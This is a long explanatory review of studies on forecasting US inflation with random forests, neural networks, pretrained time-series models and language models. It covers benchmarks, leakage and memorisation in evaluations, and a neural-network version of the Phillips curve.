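Medeiros and colleagues report that the random forest cuts forecast error by up to 30%, but they call this a cut in mean squared error in their introduction and a cut in RMSE in their results. Their tables show that RMSE is correct. The forest's average RMSE ratio over all fifteen horizons is 0.73, a cut of 27%, and its lowest is 0.68. The average cut in mean squared error would be about 47%.

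The 30% gain is measured against the random walk, which is easy to beat when forecasting inflation in single months. The random walk's error is the difference between inflation in two separate months. If the two are unrelated, this difference has twice the variance of one month's inflation. Always forecasting the average would give errors with the variance of only one month, so the ratio of its RMSE to the random walk's would be 1/√2, or 0.71.

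Monthly inflation in 1990–2015 was close to this case. Its correlation with the month before was 0.42, but correlations at lags of two to 36 months averaged only 0.01. The forest's average ratio two to twelve months ahead was 0.72, so a constant forecast equal to the period's average inflation would have done about as well. Finding the right level was still an achievement, because nobody knew that average in 1990 and the data available for fitting included the 1970s, when inflation was much higher. But finding the level is different from predicting which months would have high inflation.

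The better of the autoregression and UC-SV is a fairer benchmark. Against it, the forest's RMSE was 5–10% lower for single months and 15–17% lower for the three totals. The range for the totals may slightly overstate the forest's advantage, because Medeiros and colleagues fitted UC-SV to overlapping sums of monthly inflation, which change slowly by construction. UC-SV probably treats most of each change as a change in trend, so it behaves much like the random walk.

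Stock and Watson found that the unemployment Phillips curve was less accurate than UC-SV after 1992, which suggests that the forest would have beaten a Phillips curve. But when Agyekum and Obese compared their own forest with a Phillips curve, the forest's RMSE for twelve-month forecasts was only 2% lower.

### Other periods and other measures

Medeiros and colleagues repeated the comparison for 1990–2000 and 2001–2015. Monthly inflation was almost twice as volatile in the later period, with a standard deviation of 0.32 points against 0.17. For 2001–2015 they also ran a real-time test, in which each forecast used the FRED-MD vintage of its own date. These are some of the RMSE ratios to the random walk:

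| Period | Forecast | Autoregression | UC-SV | Ridge | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 3 months ahead | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| | 12 months ahead | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| | Total over 12 months | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 2001–2015 | 3 months ahead | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| | 12 months ahead | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| | Total over 12 months | 1.21 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
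| 2001–2015, real time | 3 months ahead | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| | 12 months ahead | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| | Total over 12 months | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

In the calm 1990s, the forest was only slightly better than the benchmarks at some horizons. For total inflation over six months, the forest and UC-SV both had a ratio of 0.98. Linear methods such as ridge regression were slightly more accurate than the forest at short horizons.

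The forest still forecast better in the real-time test. For single months its RMSE was 1–9% below that of the better univariate model, a smaller gain than with revised data at most horizons. For the twelve-month total the gain was about 25%, larger than with revised data. That is odd, because unrevised data should, if anything, make forecasts worse. The set of predictors changed from vintage to vintage, which may explain part of the difference. The result for the twelve-month total seems to depend on details of the data.

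The results for PCE inflation were similar to those for the CPI, but the results for core CPI inflation differed. At short horizons the best method was bagging, which averages linear regressions fitted to resampled data. At longer horizons the forest was best for single months, but the random walk and UC-SV were among the best methods for the totals. This fits the arithmetic above, because core inflation is more persistent than headline inflation. Repeating the last twelve months' total therefore works much better for core, and predicting a return to the average helps less. The test period ended before the inflation surge of 2021, though a later replication extends it to 2022.

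### More data, better selection or nonlinearity?

A forest uses more series than an autoregression, selects among them, and allows their relationship with inflation to be nonlinear. The ridge results show how much a linear model can gain from more data alone. For single months, the average ratio over the twelve horizons is 0.80 for the autoregression, 0.75 for ridge and 0.73 for the forest. About three quarters of the forest's improvement over the autoregression therefore comes from adding predictors to a linear equation and shrinking their coefficients.

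The evidence that the forest forecasts better than ridge is also weaker than the evidence that it forecasts better than the univariate models. For each horizon, Medeiros and colleagues calculated a model confidence set, the group of models that a test cannot distinguish from the best one. Even at a 50% confidence level, which keeps the group small, ridge was in it at fourteen of the fifteen horizons and the forest at all fifteen.

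To separate selection from nonlinearity, they built two hybrids:

- The linear hybrid uses the forest's choice of variables. For each resampled data set, it grows one tree with about 20 cuts, takes the variables that the tree used, and fits an ordinary linear regression to them. The forecast is the average over all the resampled data sets.
- The forest hybrid uses the lasso's choice of variables. The adaptive lasso picks the predictors, and a random forest then uses only those.

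The full forest's advantage would come from choosing good variables if the linear hybrid were as accurate, and from nonlinearity if the forest hybrid were. Medeiros and colleagues write that both hybrids beat the full forest one month ahead but lose to it at longer horizons, and that both variable selection and nonlinearity therefore matter.

Their tables do not quite support this. One month ahead, only the linear hybrid did better than the forest, with a ratio of 0.81 against 0.84. The forest hybrid's ratio was 0.85. At longer horizons, the forest hybrid was slightly better than the full forest at four months and tied with it at six to nine months.

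The hybrids and the adaptive lasso together make it possible to change the variables and the type of equation separately. The columns for single months show the average of the twelve ratios of a model's RMSE to the random walk's.

| Variables | Equation | Single months, 1990–2015 | Total over 12 months, 1990–2015 | Single months, real time, 2001–2015 | Total over 12 months, real time, 2001–2015 |
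|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso's choice | Linear | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Lasso's choice | Forest | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Forest's choice | Linear | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Forest's choice | Forest | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

For single months with revised data, replacing the lasso's variables with the forest's and replacing the linear equation with a forest each lower the ratio by about 0.02. For the twelve-month total, changing the equation lowers it by 0.16 or 0.17, while changing the variables lowers it by only 0.02 or 0.03. In real time, a forest with the lasso's variables matched or beat the full forest at eleven of the twelve single-month horizons. The forest's choice of variables seems to matter much less than the type of equation, except for the twelve-month total in real time.

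### What the forest equation adds

This does not necessarily mean that the relationship between inflation and its predictors is strongly nonlinear, because a forest also differs from a linear regression in other ways. For example, it averages over resampled data sets, although the linear hybrid does too.

Another is how the two equations react to unusual data. In the real-time test, the adaptive lasso was far less accurate than the random walk five months ahead, with a ratio of 1.56, while a forest that used the lasso's variables had a ratio of 0.74. The variables were therefore adequate, and the problem was probably that the linear equation extrapolated from extreme predictor values, which a forest does not do.

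The forest may also be better at finding the average level of inflation. A small error in the level barely affects forecasts for single months but builds up in a twelve-month total. Suppose a model's monthly forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.27 points, about the standard deviation of monthly inflation in 1990–2015, and are also 0.05 points too high on average. The bias raises the RMSE for a single month by less than 2%. Over twelve months, the bias adds up to 0.6 points, while the random errors partly cancel if they are independent. The bias then raises the RMSE for the total by 19%.

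This would explain why the linear methods do well for single months and badly for totals. For 1990–2000, they were fitted to data going back to the 1960s, which may have pulled their forecasts towards too high an average. A forest gives most weight to past months that resemble the current one, and in the 1990s those were mostly months of moderate inflation. This weighting is a kind of nonlinearity, but a linear model with a local mean, which Faust and Wright recommended, might achieve much of the same gain, and none of the 21 methods was a model of that kind.

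There is better evidence that some of the nonlinearity is real. Medeiros and colleagues added the squares and pairwise products of the predictors to the adaptive lasso, which allowed for curves and interactions without changing the estimation method. The extra terms made the one-month forecast worse, raising the ratio from 0.84 to 0.91. The ratio fell at every other horizon, for example from 0.75 to 0.70 six months ahead and from 0.96 to 0.80 for the twelve-month total. At those horizons, this polynomial model was almost as accurate as the forest. Boosted trees, which also capture interactions, had a lower ratio than the forest for the twelve-month total, at 0.71 against 0.77.

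### Which predictors matter

Medeiros and colleagues measured how much the forest relied on each predictor by shuffling that predictor's values and recording how much less accurate the forecasts became. They tested each tree on the months missing from its resampled data. For ridge and the adaptive lasso, they measured reliance on each predictor by the size of its coefficient multiplied by the predictor's standard deviation.

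The forest relied mostly on other price indexes, interest and exchange rates, employment and housing. Ridge regression relied mostly on past CPI inflation, other prices and employment. Medeiros and colleagues liken ridge to a backward-looking Phillips curve, and the forest to a nonlinear Phillips curve in which many separate price indexes replace past inflation. The comparison is loose, because neither model has a term for the unemployment gap, and employment can forecast inflation for reasons other than slack. The labour market also has more chances to appear important, because the FRED-MD list has 32 labour-market series and only five for the stock market.

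The variables the lasso selected changed a lot with the forecast horizon. For one-month forecasts in 1990–2000, the top variables included consumer prices without medical care and producer prices of finished goods. For twelve-month forecasts, they were unfilled orders for durable goods and housing starts in the Midwest. There is no obvious reason why the Midwest would matter more than the rest of the country, so its housing starts may just have fitted slightly better than the other, similar housing series.

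None of the three methods gave much weight to the factors, four indexes that summarise the common movements of all the series. Forecasts based mainly on factors were also poor, with an average ratio of 0.84, no better than the autoregression's. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that factors compress the data too much. An inflation forecast may depend on details, such as the price of one type of good, that an index of the whole economy hides.

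### Recessions

Medeiros and colleagues compared the random forest's mean squared error with those of competing models, separately for recessions and expansions. For total inflation over twelve months, the forest's error was lower than UC-SV's by 4.4 squared percentage points in recessions and by 0.15 in expansions. The difference in expansions was not statistically significant.

Only 34 of the 312 months were in recessions, but by these averages they account for nearly four fifths of the forest's total reduction in mean squared error relative to UC-SV. Much of that reduction probably comes from the 2008 recession, when falling oil prices cut the CPI by 1.8% in a single month and twelve-month inflation fell from more than 5% to about −2% within a year. Models that carried forward the high inflation of mid-2008 made very large errors.

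The size of the forest's gain depends heavily on that one unusual recession, but the gain is fairly regular. Over rolling four-year periods, the forest had the lowest RMSE for the twelve-month total 68% of the time, compared with 24% for UC-SV and 8% for the random walk. Its mean absolute error, which gives less weight to large misses, was also lower than UC-SV's, with a ratio to the random walk of 0.77 against 0.89.

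### Taking the methods apart

Goulet Coulombe and three co-authors took a more systematic approach in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* They built 46 models from interchangeable parts and measured how much each part contributed. Their two base models were an autoregression and the same autoregression with a few factors from 134 FRED-MD series. They varied four parts:

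| Part | Standard choice | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the equation | Linear | Random forest, kernel ridge regression |
| Regularisation | A few factors | Ridge, lasso, elastic net |
| Choosing settings such as the number of lags | A statistical criterion that penalises extra terms | Cross-validation, which tests each setting on data held back from fitting |
| Measure of fit | Squared errors | A measure that ignores small errors and counts larger ones in proportion to their size |

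Kernel ridge regression forecasts from the similarity between the current month and each past month. It measures the distance d between the two months' predictors and calculates the similarity as

similarity = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The forecast is a weighted sum of these similarities, and the model estimates one weight for each past month with a ridge penalty. If σ is 1, a past month at a distance of 1 has a similarity of 0.61, and one at a distance of 3 has a similarity of 0.01. Months at large distances therefore have almost no effect on the forecast, and the relationship can take any smooth shape.

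The study covered 1980–2017, with horizons from one to 24 months and five targets: industrial production, the unemployment rate, CPI inflation, housing starts and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. For inflation, the target was the average rate over the whole horizon. The accuracy measure was the out-of-sample R², which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the target. A rise in R² from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the root mean squared error by about 6%. Comparing models that differed in only one part, for the same target and month, isolated the effect of that part.

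Across the five targets, nonlinearity helped most, raising the R² by up to 23 percentage points, with larger gains at long horizons. Adding more series to the autoregression also helped, mostly at long horizons. The alternatives to factors were usually no better and sometimes much worse. Cross-validation made little difference on average, and the alternative measure of fit mostly reduced accuracy.

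The two studies may disagree about factors because they forecast different sets of variables. The common movements in FRED-MD series are largely those of output and employment, so factors should suit industrial production and unemployment better than inflation. Even in the results of Goulet Coulombe and his co-authors, replacing factors with alternatives worsened forecasts least for inflation and housing.

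Their results are also less clear about nonlinearity for inflation alone. The random forest was significantly more accurate than the autoregression at horizons of three, nine and twelve months, but the most accurate model at those horizons was a kernel ridge regression that used only past inflation. Larger data sets were therefore not essential, though they became more useful as the horizon grew. In plots of cumulative errors for twelve-month forecasts, nonlinear models and larger data sets clearly helped for every target except inflation.

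They also tested when nonlinearity pays by relating its gain to economic conditions at the date of each forecast. These are the estimates for horizons of nine to 24 months, averaged over all five targets:

| Conditions when the forecaster makes the forecast | Effect on the gain from nonlinearity (points of R²) |
|---|---|
| Average conditions | 9.0 |
| Uncertainty one standard deviation higher | +18.0 |
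| Financial conditions one standard deviation tighter | +7.2 |
| House price growth one standard deviation higher | −9.7 |

With everything else at its average level, these estimates imply that nonlinear models do worse than linear ones when uncertainty is one standard deviation below average. A forecaster could act on this, because the measures refer to conditions at the time of the forecast. But the estimates combine five targets, and inflation may not follow the same pattern. In the contest run by Goulet Coulombe and his co-authors, linear models gave the best inflation forecasts at most horizons during recessions. Medeiros and colleagues instead found that the forest's advantage grows in recessions. The contest began in 1980, so it includes the recessions of the early 1980s, when inflation was falling from a much higher level. The two studies also use different linear models. Both cover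 few recessions, so one or two episodes could account for the difference.

### Contrary results and a refinement

Other comparisons are less favourable to machine learning. Ülke, Sahin and Subasi compared machine-learning and time-series models on US data for 1984–2014, and the machine-learning models won seven of sixteen comparisons. That is about what chance would produce, although the comparisons are not independent because they share the same history. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, found that shrinkage was essential and that nonlinearity brought only small improvements. They mainly study the risk of high unemployment, so their result is only indirect evidence about inflation, but it contradicts the view that nonlinearity is generally the most valuable part of machine learning.

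Beck and Wolf (2025), in *Forecasting Inflation With the Hedged Random Forest*, accept the forest as the leading method and try to improve it. Instead of averaging the trees equally, their version chooses weights that minimise the expected squared error of the combined forecast:

expected squared error = (average error)² + variance of the error

Both terms depend on the weights, which must add up to one but can be negative. The sum of their absolute values cannot exceed two, so the negative weights cannot add up to less than −0.5.

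A negative weight helps when a poor forecast's errors tend to be larger versions of a better forecast's errors. Suppose the errors of trees A and B average zero, have standard deviations of 1 and 2, and have a correlation of 0.8. Equal weights give an RMSE of 1.43, which is worse than the RMSE of 1 from tree A alone. The best weights, 1.33 for A and −0.33 for B, reduce the RMSE to 0.89 because subtracting some of B's forecast cancels part of the error they share.

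Beck and Wolf tested the method on the twelve-month inflation rate for 1990–2023, with 111 FRED-MD series and a window of 360 months. They forecast this rate both directly and by combining forecasts of each monthly change with the changes already known. For the CPI one month ahead, using monthly changes reduced the RMSE from 0.8 to 0.3 percentage points, mainly because eleven of the twelve changes are already known when the forecast is made. At twelve months, when none are known, the RMSE was 1.8 points, slightly worse than the direct forecast's 1.7.

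Averaged over the twelve horizons, the hedged forest's RMSE was 3–5% lower than the standard forest's for the four US inflation measures. The improvement was largest for core CPI. Beck and Wolf did not compare either forest with an autoregression, UC-SV or a Phillips curve.

Much of the gain came from emphasising recent errors. To estimate which trees are accurate, Beck and Wolf gave each month's errors 15% less weight than the next month's, so about 86% of the weight fell on the latest twelve months. When they weighted all months equally, the average ratio to the standard forest rose from 0.96 to about 1.00 for core CPI and from 0.98 to slightly above one for core PCE. The trees that forecast best seem to change over time, and a standard forest does not adjust for this.

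Negative weights also let a forest make forecasts outside the range of past inflation, which a standard forest cannot do. If tree A in the example forecasts 8% and tree B forecasts 5%, the combined forecast is 9%, even if inflation has never been above 8%.

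## How accurate are neural networks and pretrained models?

Neural networks, like the hedged forest, can forecast inflation above its past range. Economists have tried them on US inflation for two decades, and in careful comparisons they are at best about as accurate as the random forest. The following studies usually use an autoregression as the benchmark, and none includes a standard Phillips curve.

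### General-purpose networks

In one of the early tests, *Inflation Forecasting Using a Neural Network* (2005), Emi Nakamura found that a simple network beat autoregressions on average one and two quarters ahead.

In *Nonlinear Inflation Forecasting with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Anna Almosova and Niek Andresen (2023) trained an LSTM only on past monthly CPI inflation. It was slightly more accurate than an autoregression and a feed-forward network, but about as accurate as a seasonal autoregression, which also uses inflation in the same month of earlier years. Paranhos notes that this LSTM did best at long horizons and that the results depended on the network's size and layout.

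Paranhos used far more data, and her conclusions became more cautious over time. In *Predicting Inflation with Neural Networks*, Paranhos (2021) reported that networks usually beat standard benchmarks (an autoregression with one lag, UC-SV and an autoregression with added factors), especially one and two years ahead. By 2023 she had added the random forest, the lasso and other machine-learning models to the comparison, and she described the networks as competitive but "not outstanding".

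The 2023 version forecasts CPI inflation for single months up to two years ahead, using revised FRED-MD data. The table shows each model's RMSE divided by that of an autoregression. One feed-forward network uses only the CPI and its components, while the other network and the LSTM use the remaining 118 series.

| Forecasts for | Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
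| 1993–2006 | UC-SV | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.91 |
| | Random forest | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| | Feed-forward, CPI data | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| | Feed-forward, other data | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| | LSTM, other data | 0.85 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 2006–2019 | UC-SV | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| | Random forest | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
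| | Feed-forward, CPI data | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| | Feed-forward, other data | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| | LSTM, other data | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The random forest beat the autoregression in all ten comparisons, which none of the three neural networks did. The ratio of the forest's error to the autoregression's averaged 0.93, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the networks. The networks may have been at a disadvantage because Paranhos re-estimated them only every four years to save computing time.

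At three and six months ahead, the best network also changed between the two periods. The network with CPI data was the most accurate of the three before 2006, but the one with other data was clearly better afterwards, so a forecaster who chose by past accuracy in 2006 would have chosen a less accurate network for the later period.

Single episodes explain some of the results. The LSTM's ratio of 0.88 three months ahead comes entirely from the 2008 financial crisis, when the autoregression did especially badly and the LSTM reacted less to the sudden fall in prices.

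Ridge regression had ratios between 1.03 and 1.36 in 2006–2019, but Medeiros and colleagues, using the same database, found it nearly as accurate as the random forest. The researcher's choice of settings may therefore matter as much as the type of model.

### Why the same network gives different forecasts

Gradient descent stops when no small change in the weights reduces the error. A network usually has many such stopping points, and the random starting weights determine which one training reaches.

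A network with one node and one weight is enough to show this. Its forecast is

forecast = max(0, v × x)

The data contain two observations, one with x = 1 and one with x = −1, and the outcome was 1 in both. If v starts at 0.5, gradient descent moves it to 1. The network is then exactly right for x = 1 but forecasts 0 for x = −1. If v starts at −0.5, it moves to −1, and the network is right only for x = −1. Both networks have a sum of squared errors of 1, so they fit the data equally well. But for x = 2, the first forecasts 2 and the second forecasts 0.

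The average of the two networks forecasts 0.5 for both observations, and its sum of squared errors is 0.5, half that of either network. The improvement follows from an identity that holds for any set of forecasts of the same outcome:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the forecasts − variance of the forecasts around their average

For x = 1, the forecasts are 1 and 0 and the outcome is 1. The average squared error is 0.5, the variance of the forecasts is 0.25, and the squared error of the average forecast is 0.25.

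Averaging the forecasts of several neural networks gives a squared error no higher than the networks' average squared error. The reduction equals the variance of their forecasts, so averaging helps more when the networks disagree more. The average forecast can be worse than the best single network, but nobody knows in advance which one that will be. Averaging also doesn't remove any error that all the networks share.

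Paranhos averaged 1,400 runs, and their results varied most for her largest network. A single run of a large network is therefore one draw from a wide range of possible results. A researcher who tries several starting points and publishes the run with the smallest out-of-sample error overstates the model's accuracy.

### Is the sample too small?

When Medeiros and colleagues compared inflation forecasts for 1990–2015, a three-layer network was generally the least accurate of the nonlinear models. It had almost 17,000 weights and constants to estimate from fewer than 500 months of data, so a shortage of data is an obvious explanation.

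Paranhos's results don't fit that explanation very well. Her largest network has about 45 times as many weights and constants as theirs, yet it was roughly as accurate as the lasso. Cutting it from 128 nodes per layer to four left 22,725 weights and constants and made it less accurate, raising its average ratio from 0.95 to 0.98. The smaller LSTM, with 1,125 weights and constants instead of 51,017, was also slightly less accurate on average, although it did better six months ahead in 2006–2019. The number of weights per month of data is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. Stopping the fitting early and averaging many runs may matter more.

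Still, none of these networks clearly beat the forest, and a longer history might have helped them. The monthly CPI has only about 800 observations since 1960. Some researchers get around this limit by training a network on other data before training it on inflation figures.

### Models trained on other series

A time-series foundation model is a large network trained on many thousands of series, such as electricity use, web traffic, retail sales and weather. It can then forecast inflation from past inflation with no further fitting. Google's TimesFM has 200 million weights and was trained on about 100 billion data points.

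The first version of Amazon's Chronos borrows its method from language models, which predict the next word in a text. It rescales a series, divides the range of values into bins and replaces each value with its bin number. If the range starts at −0.2 and has four bins, each 0.2 points wide, monthly inflation of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 becomes 2, 3, 4, 3. The network then estimates how likely each bin is to come next, based on patterns in all its training series.

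Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2024), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, tested six of these models on 120 FRED-MD series. Only Chronos, TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai were competitive with a one-lag autoregression. The table shows median RMSE ratios to that autoregression for 1985–2019 forecasts of the price series, which include the CPI, the PCE index, their main components and producer prices. A Bayesian vector autoregression is a linear system in which every series depends on the past values of all the series, with coefficients shrunk towards simple default values.

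| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.990 |
| Small network, the series' own last 12 values | 0.990 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.964 |
| Moirai | 1.024 | 0.947 | 0.946 | 0.942 |
| Chronos | 1.016 | 0.945 | 0.934 | 0.942 |
| TimesFM | 1.010 | 1.015 | 0.960 | 0.972 |

One month ahead, all three pretrained models were less accurate than the autoregression. At longer horizons, Chronos and Moirai had errors about 5–7% smaller than the autoregression's. But a small network fitted only to the series being forecast had errors 3–4% smaller, so billions of extra data points reduced errors by only another two or three percentage points. Either the sample size is not the main problem, or electricity and web-traffic data are a poor substitute for a longer history of inflation.

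The benchmark may explain part of the gain. An autoregression with one lag and a coefficient of 0.6 carries only 0.2% of today's deviation from average inflation forward twelve months. Its year-ahead forecast is therefore roughly the average since 1960, which includes the high inflation of the 1970s. If that average is 0.1 points a month too high and monthly inflation has a standard deviation of 0.27 points, a model that only corrected the average would have a ratio of 0.94, the same as Chronos and Moirai.

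Some forecasts were also much worse than the medians. Six months ahead, TimesFM's RMSE for one price series was 1.63 times the autoregression's. Across all 120 series, the worst ratio one month ahead was 7.27, for Lag-Llama, while the Bayesian vector autoregression's worst was 1.16. Carriero and colleagues partly fixed this by letting the linear system make the forecast and using a pretrained model only to predict that system's errors. For Moirai, this cut the worst ratio one month ahead from 1.44 to 1.14. The combination also had a slightly lower median than the linear system up to six months ahead, and practically the same median at twelve.

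Chronos-2 was more accurate than the original Chronos one month ahead, with a median ratio of 0.945 across all 120 series, against 0.961. It was also more accurate than both linear systems in the comparison at every reported horizon. Carriero and colleagues made only marginal gains by further training TimesFM and Moirai on the FRED-MD series.

### What the pretrained models had already seen

The forecasts for 1985–2019 come from models trained in 2024 or later. The training data for three of the six, including Moirai, contained a large part of FRED-MD, so these models may have been trained on the inflation figures they later forecast. This is a form of leakage, which means fitting a model with information that was not available at the forecast date. Researchers can't easily undo it, because the training data are undated and retraining such a large model for every forecast month would cost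 too much.

Carriero and colleagues measured how much hindsight could improve forecasts by giving it to the linear models too. They estimated these models once, on all the data up to December 2022, and then forecast 1985–2019. Each forecast still started from past data, so hindsight affected only the coefficients. The linear models now beat the autoregression for most series at every horizon and were much more accurate than Moirai and TimesFM.

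The experiment shows that even indirect hindsight can produce a large gain, but it does not prove that the pretrained models used hindsight. Moirai probably did not memorise the price series, since its median error one month ahead was 2% larger than the autoregression's.

In a later paper, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, the same economists built a pretrained model that can't have seen the outcomes. It has about one million weights, and they trained it in two steps:

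1. They pretrained the network on about ten million simulated series with trends, cycles, sudden breaks and spikes. None of these series is real, so the network has no economic history to memorise.
2. For each forecast month, they took the FRED-MD vintage of that date and fitted several standard linear models to it. They simulated new data from those models, added resampled blocks of the vintage itself, and trained the network further on the result.

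The second step takes nine minutes of training, so they could repeat it for about 300 forecast months, from August 1999 to December 2024. Using vintages also prevents a less obvious form of leakage, where a model learns from revised figures that nobody had at the time. They compared the forecasts with the data as published about six months later and left out those for the first half of 2020.

For the 18 price series, the median ratio of MACROCAST's forecast error to that of an autoregression with one lag was 0.962 one month ahead, and the improvement was statistically significant for more than half the series. From three months ahead, the ratio was about 0.998, which is practically no gain. Chronos-2, which lacks MACROCAST's protection against leakage, had a ratio of 0.953 at one month and was no better than MACROCAST at longer horizons.

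The forecast target explains much of this difference from the earlier study. The standard FRED-MD transformation turns most price indexes into the change in monthly inflation from one month to the next. This removes the average level of inflation, so a model can't beat the autoregression by estimating that level more accurately. The lack of a gain beyond the first few months is therefore consistent with Chronos and Moirai having owed much of their earlier advantage to better estimates of the level.

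### Forecasts from language models

In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (2024), Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici of the St. Louis Fed asked Google's PaLM, a large language model, to forecast CPI inflation as of various dates in 2019–2023. They told it to use only information available at each date. According to Carriero and colleagues, PaLM's forecasts had lower mean squared errors than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons.

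This would be remarkable, since professional surveys have been the hardest forecasts to beat. But PaLM's training text included news and analysis from much of the period it was forecasting. Its forecast for early 2021 could reflect 2022 articles about how high inflation had risen.

A model can look skilful by memorising only a few outcomes. Suppose it has memorised the exact figure for a share p of months and is as accurate as the survey in the others. Its RMSE ratio to the survey is then √(1 − p). With p at 10% the ratio is 0.95, and at 20% it is 0.89, an improvement similar to many that researchers report for machine learning. The effect is larger if the model has memorised the most dramatic months, which newspapers wrote most about. If a tenth of the months account for half the survey's total squared error and the model has memorised only those, the ratio is 0.71.

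Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu tested directly for such recall in *The Memorization Problem* (2025) by asking a language model for specific past values of economic and financial series. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), the model often reproduced figures from before its training cutoff almost exactly. Neither telling it to respect a historical boundary nor masking details in the prompt prevented this. The instruction that Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici gave PaLM is therefore weak protection against recall.

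Models may not be able to follow such an instruction precisely, because they can't reliably exclude a figure without recalling exactly when it came out. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve study which found that language models recall the dates of economic releases only approximately and sometimes miss them by several days.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* proposes a statistical test for whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorisation. The test can detect contamination but can't remove it. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out an econometric framework for using these models in research, argues that economists can manage the problem through their choice of model and research design. This requires knowing something about the model's training data. If all the training text dates from before the forecast period, the model can't have memorised the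 outcome.

### Forecasts made before the release

The cleanest test of accuracy is to record a forecast before the statistical agency publishes the figure. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, did this for sixteen US indicators released from December 2025 to early May 2026. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3 access to web search and asked each for a new estimate every hour until the release. These are nowcasts, estimates for a month that is ending or already over but has no official figure yet.

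The researchers also let a model keep estimating for five days after a release, and its estimates moved straight to the published number. This confirms that web search would have ruined a test on past data, however carefully they had worded the prompt.

Inflation was one of the subjects on which the language models performed worst. For part of the comparison, Zhao and colleagues simulated a one-dollar bet every hour, at prices from a prediction market, on the range containing a model's latest estimate. For the CPI, the Cleveland Fed's inflation nowcast and the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of economists both earned more than each of the four language models. For unemployment, the best language model did better than the Chicago Fed's nowcast, and for GDP, three of the four beat the Atlanta Fed's.

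The betting results cover only the February and March figures. Some releases had more than a thousand bets, but hourly bets on the same release mostly win or lose together, so for the CPI there are effectively only two outcomes.

A broader score covers all sixteen indicators and gives more weight to those whose surprises usually move share prices more. Bloomberg's median forecast scores zero. GPT-5 effectively tied with it at 0.004, and the other three models scored below zero. The CPI, the PCE price index and retail sales accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall.

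One example suggests that the models were slow to use public data. GPT-5's estimate of CPI inflation for March 2026 stayed near 2.7% until 8 April, two days before the CPI release. It then jumped to about 3% on the day that an official report on petrol stocks and the minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting were published. Energy prices had risen 10.9% in March, and petrol prices are public long before the CPI comes out.

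The models also strayed too far from the consensus, Bloomberg's median forecast. In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared a single copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a team of copies in which one coordinated, one did research and one checked the result. Actual figures differed from the consensus by an average of 0.62 times the usual surprise for that indicator. The single model's estimates differed by 0.97 times the usual surprise and were on the correct side of the consensus only 38% of the time, compared with 0.26 and 54% for the team. The team scored 0.020 and the single model −0.080.

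These are small samples, and much stronger models have appeared since. The results also provide little evidence about the forecasts that matter most to a central bank, because nowcasts extend only a few weeks ahead. A live test of year-ahead forecasts takes a year to produce its first result and a decade to produce ten that don't overlap, and by then the model is long out of date. Retraining for every forecast date avoids the wait, but so far researchers have managed it only with small models such as MACROCAST.

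## What happens when a machine-learning model is built as a Phillips curve?

The networks in the previous section turn hundreds of series into a single inflation forecast. If that forecast is 4%, a forecaster can't tell whether it comes from a shortage of workers, rising inflation expectations or expensive oil, and Shapley values are unreliable when the series move together. A Phillips curve has a separate term for each of those causes, but the forecaster has to supply measures of slack and expected inflation, which nobody can observe directly.

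*A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap* (Goulet Coulombe, 2022) presents the Hemisphere Neural Network (HNN), which keeps the terms of the Phillips curve but estimates each one with a neural network from a large group of series.

### A network for each term

The two equations have the same form:

Phillips curve: inflation = expected inflation − β × (u − u*) + supply shock

HNN: forecast = long-run expectations + short-run expectations + real activity + commodity prices

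Goulet Coulombe sorted about a hundred quarterly series into groups and gave each group its own block of the network.

| Block | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Long-run expectations | Only the date |
| Short-run expectations | 27 series: past CPI inflation, other consumer and producer prices, and inflation forecasts by professionals and households |
| Real activity | 72 series on employment, unemployment, vacancies, hours, output and capacity utilisation |
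| Commodity prices | 4 series, including the price of oil |

The network then produces a forecast as follows:

1. For each series, take four quarterly values and the averages over two, four and eight quarters. The 72 activity series give 504 inputs.
2. Feed each group into its own block, with no connections between blocks. Each block outputs one number per quarter.
3. Add the four numbers. The sum is the forecast of inflation in the next quarter.
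4. Compare the sum with actual inflation, and adjust the weights in all the blocks together by gradient descent.

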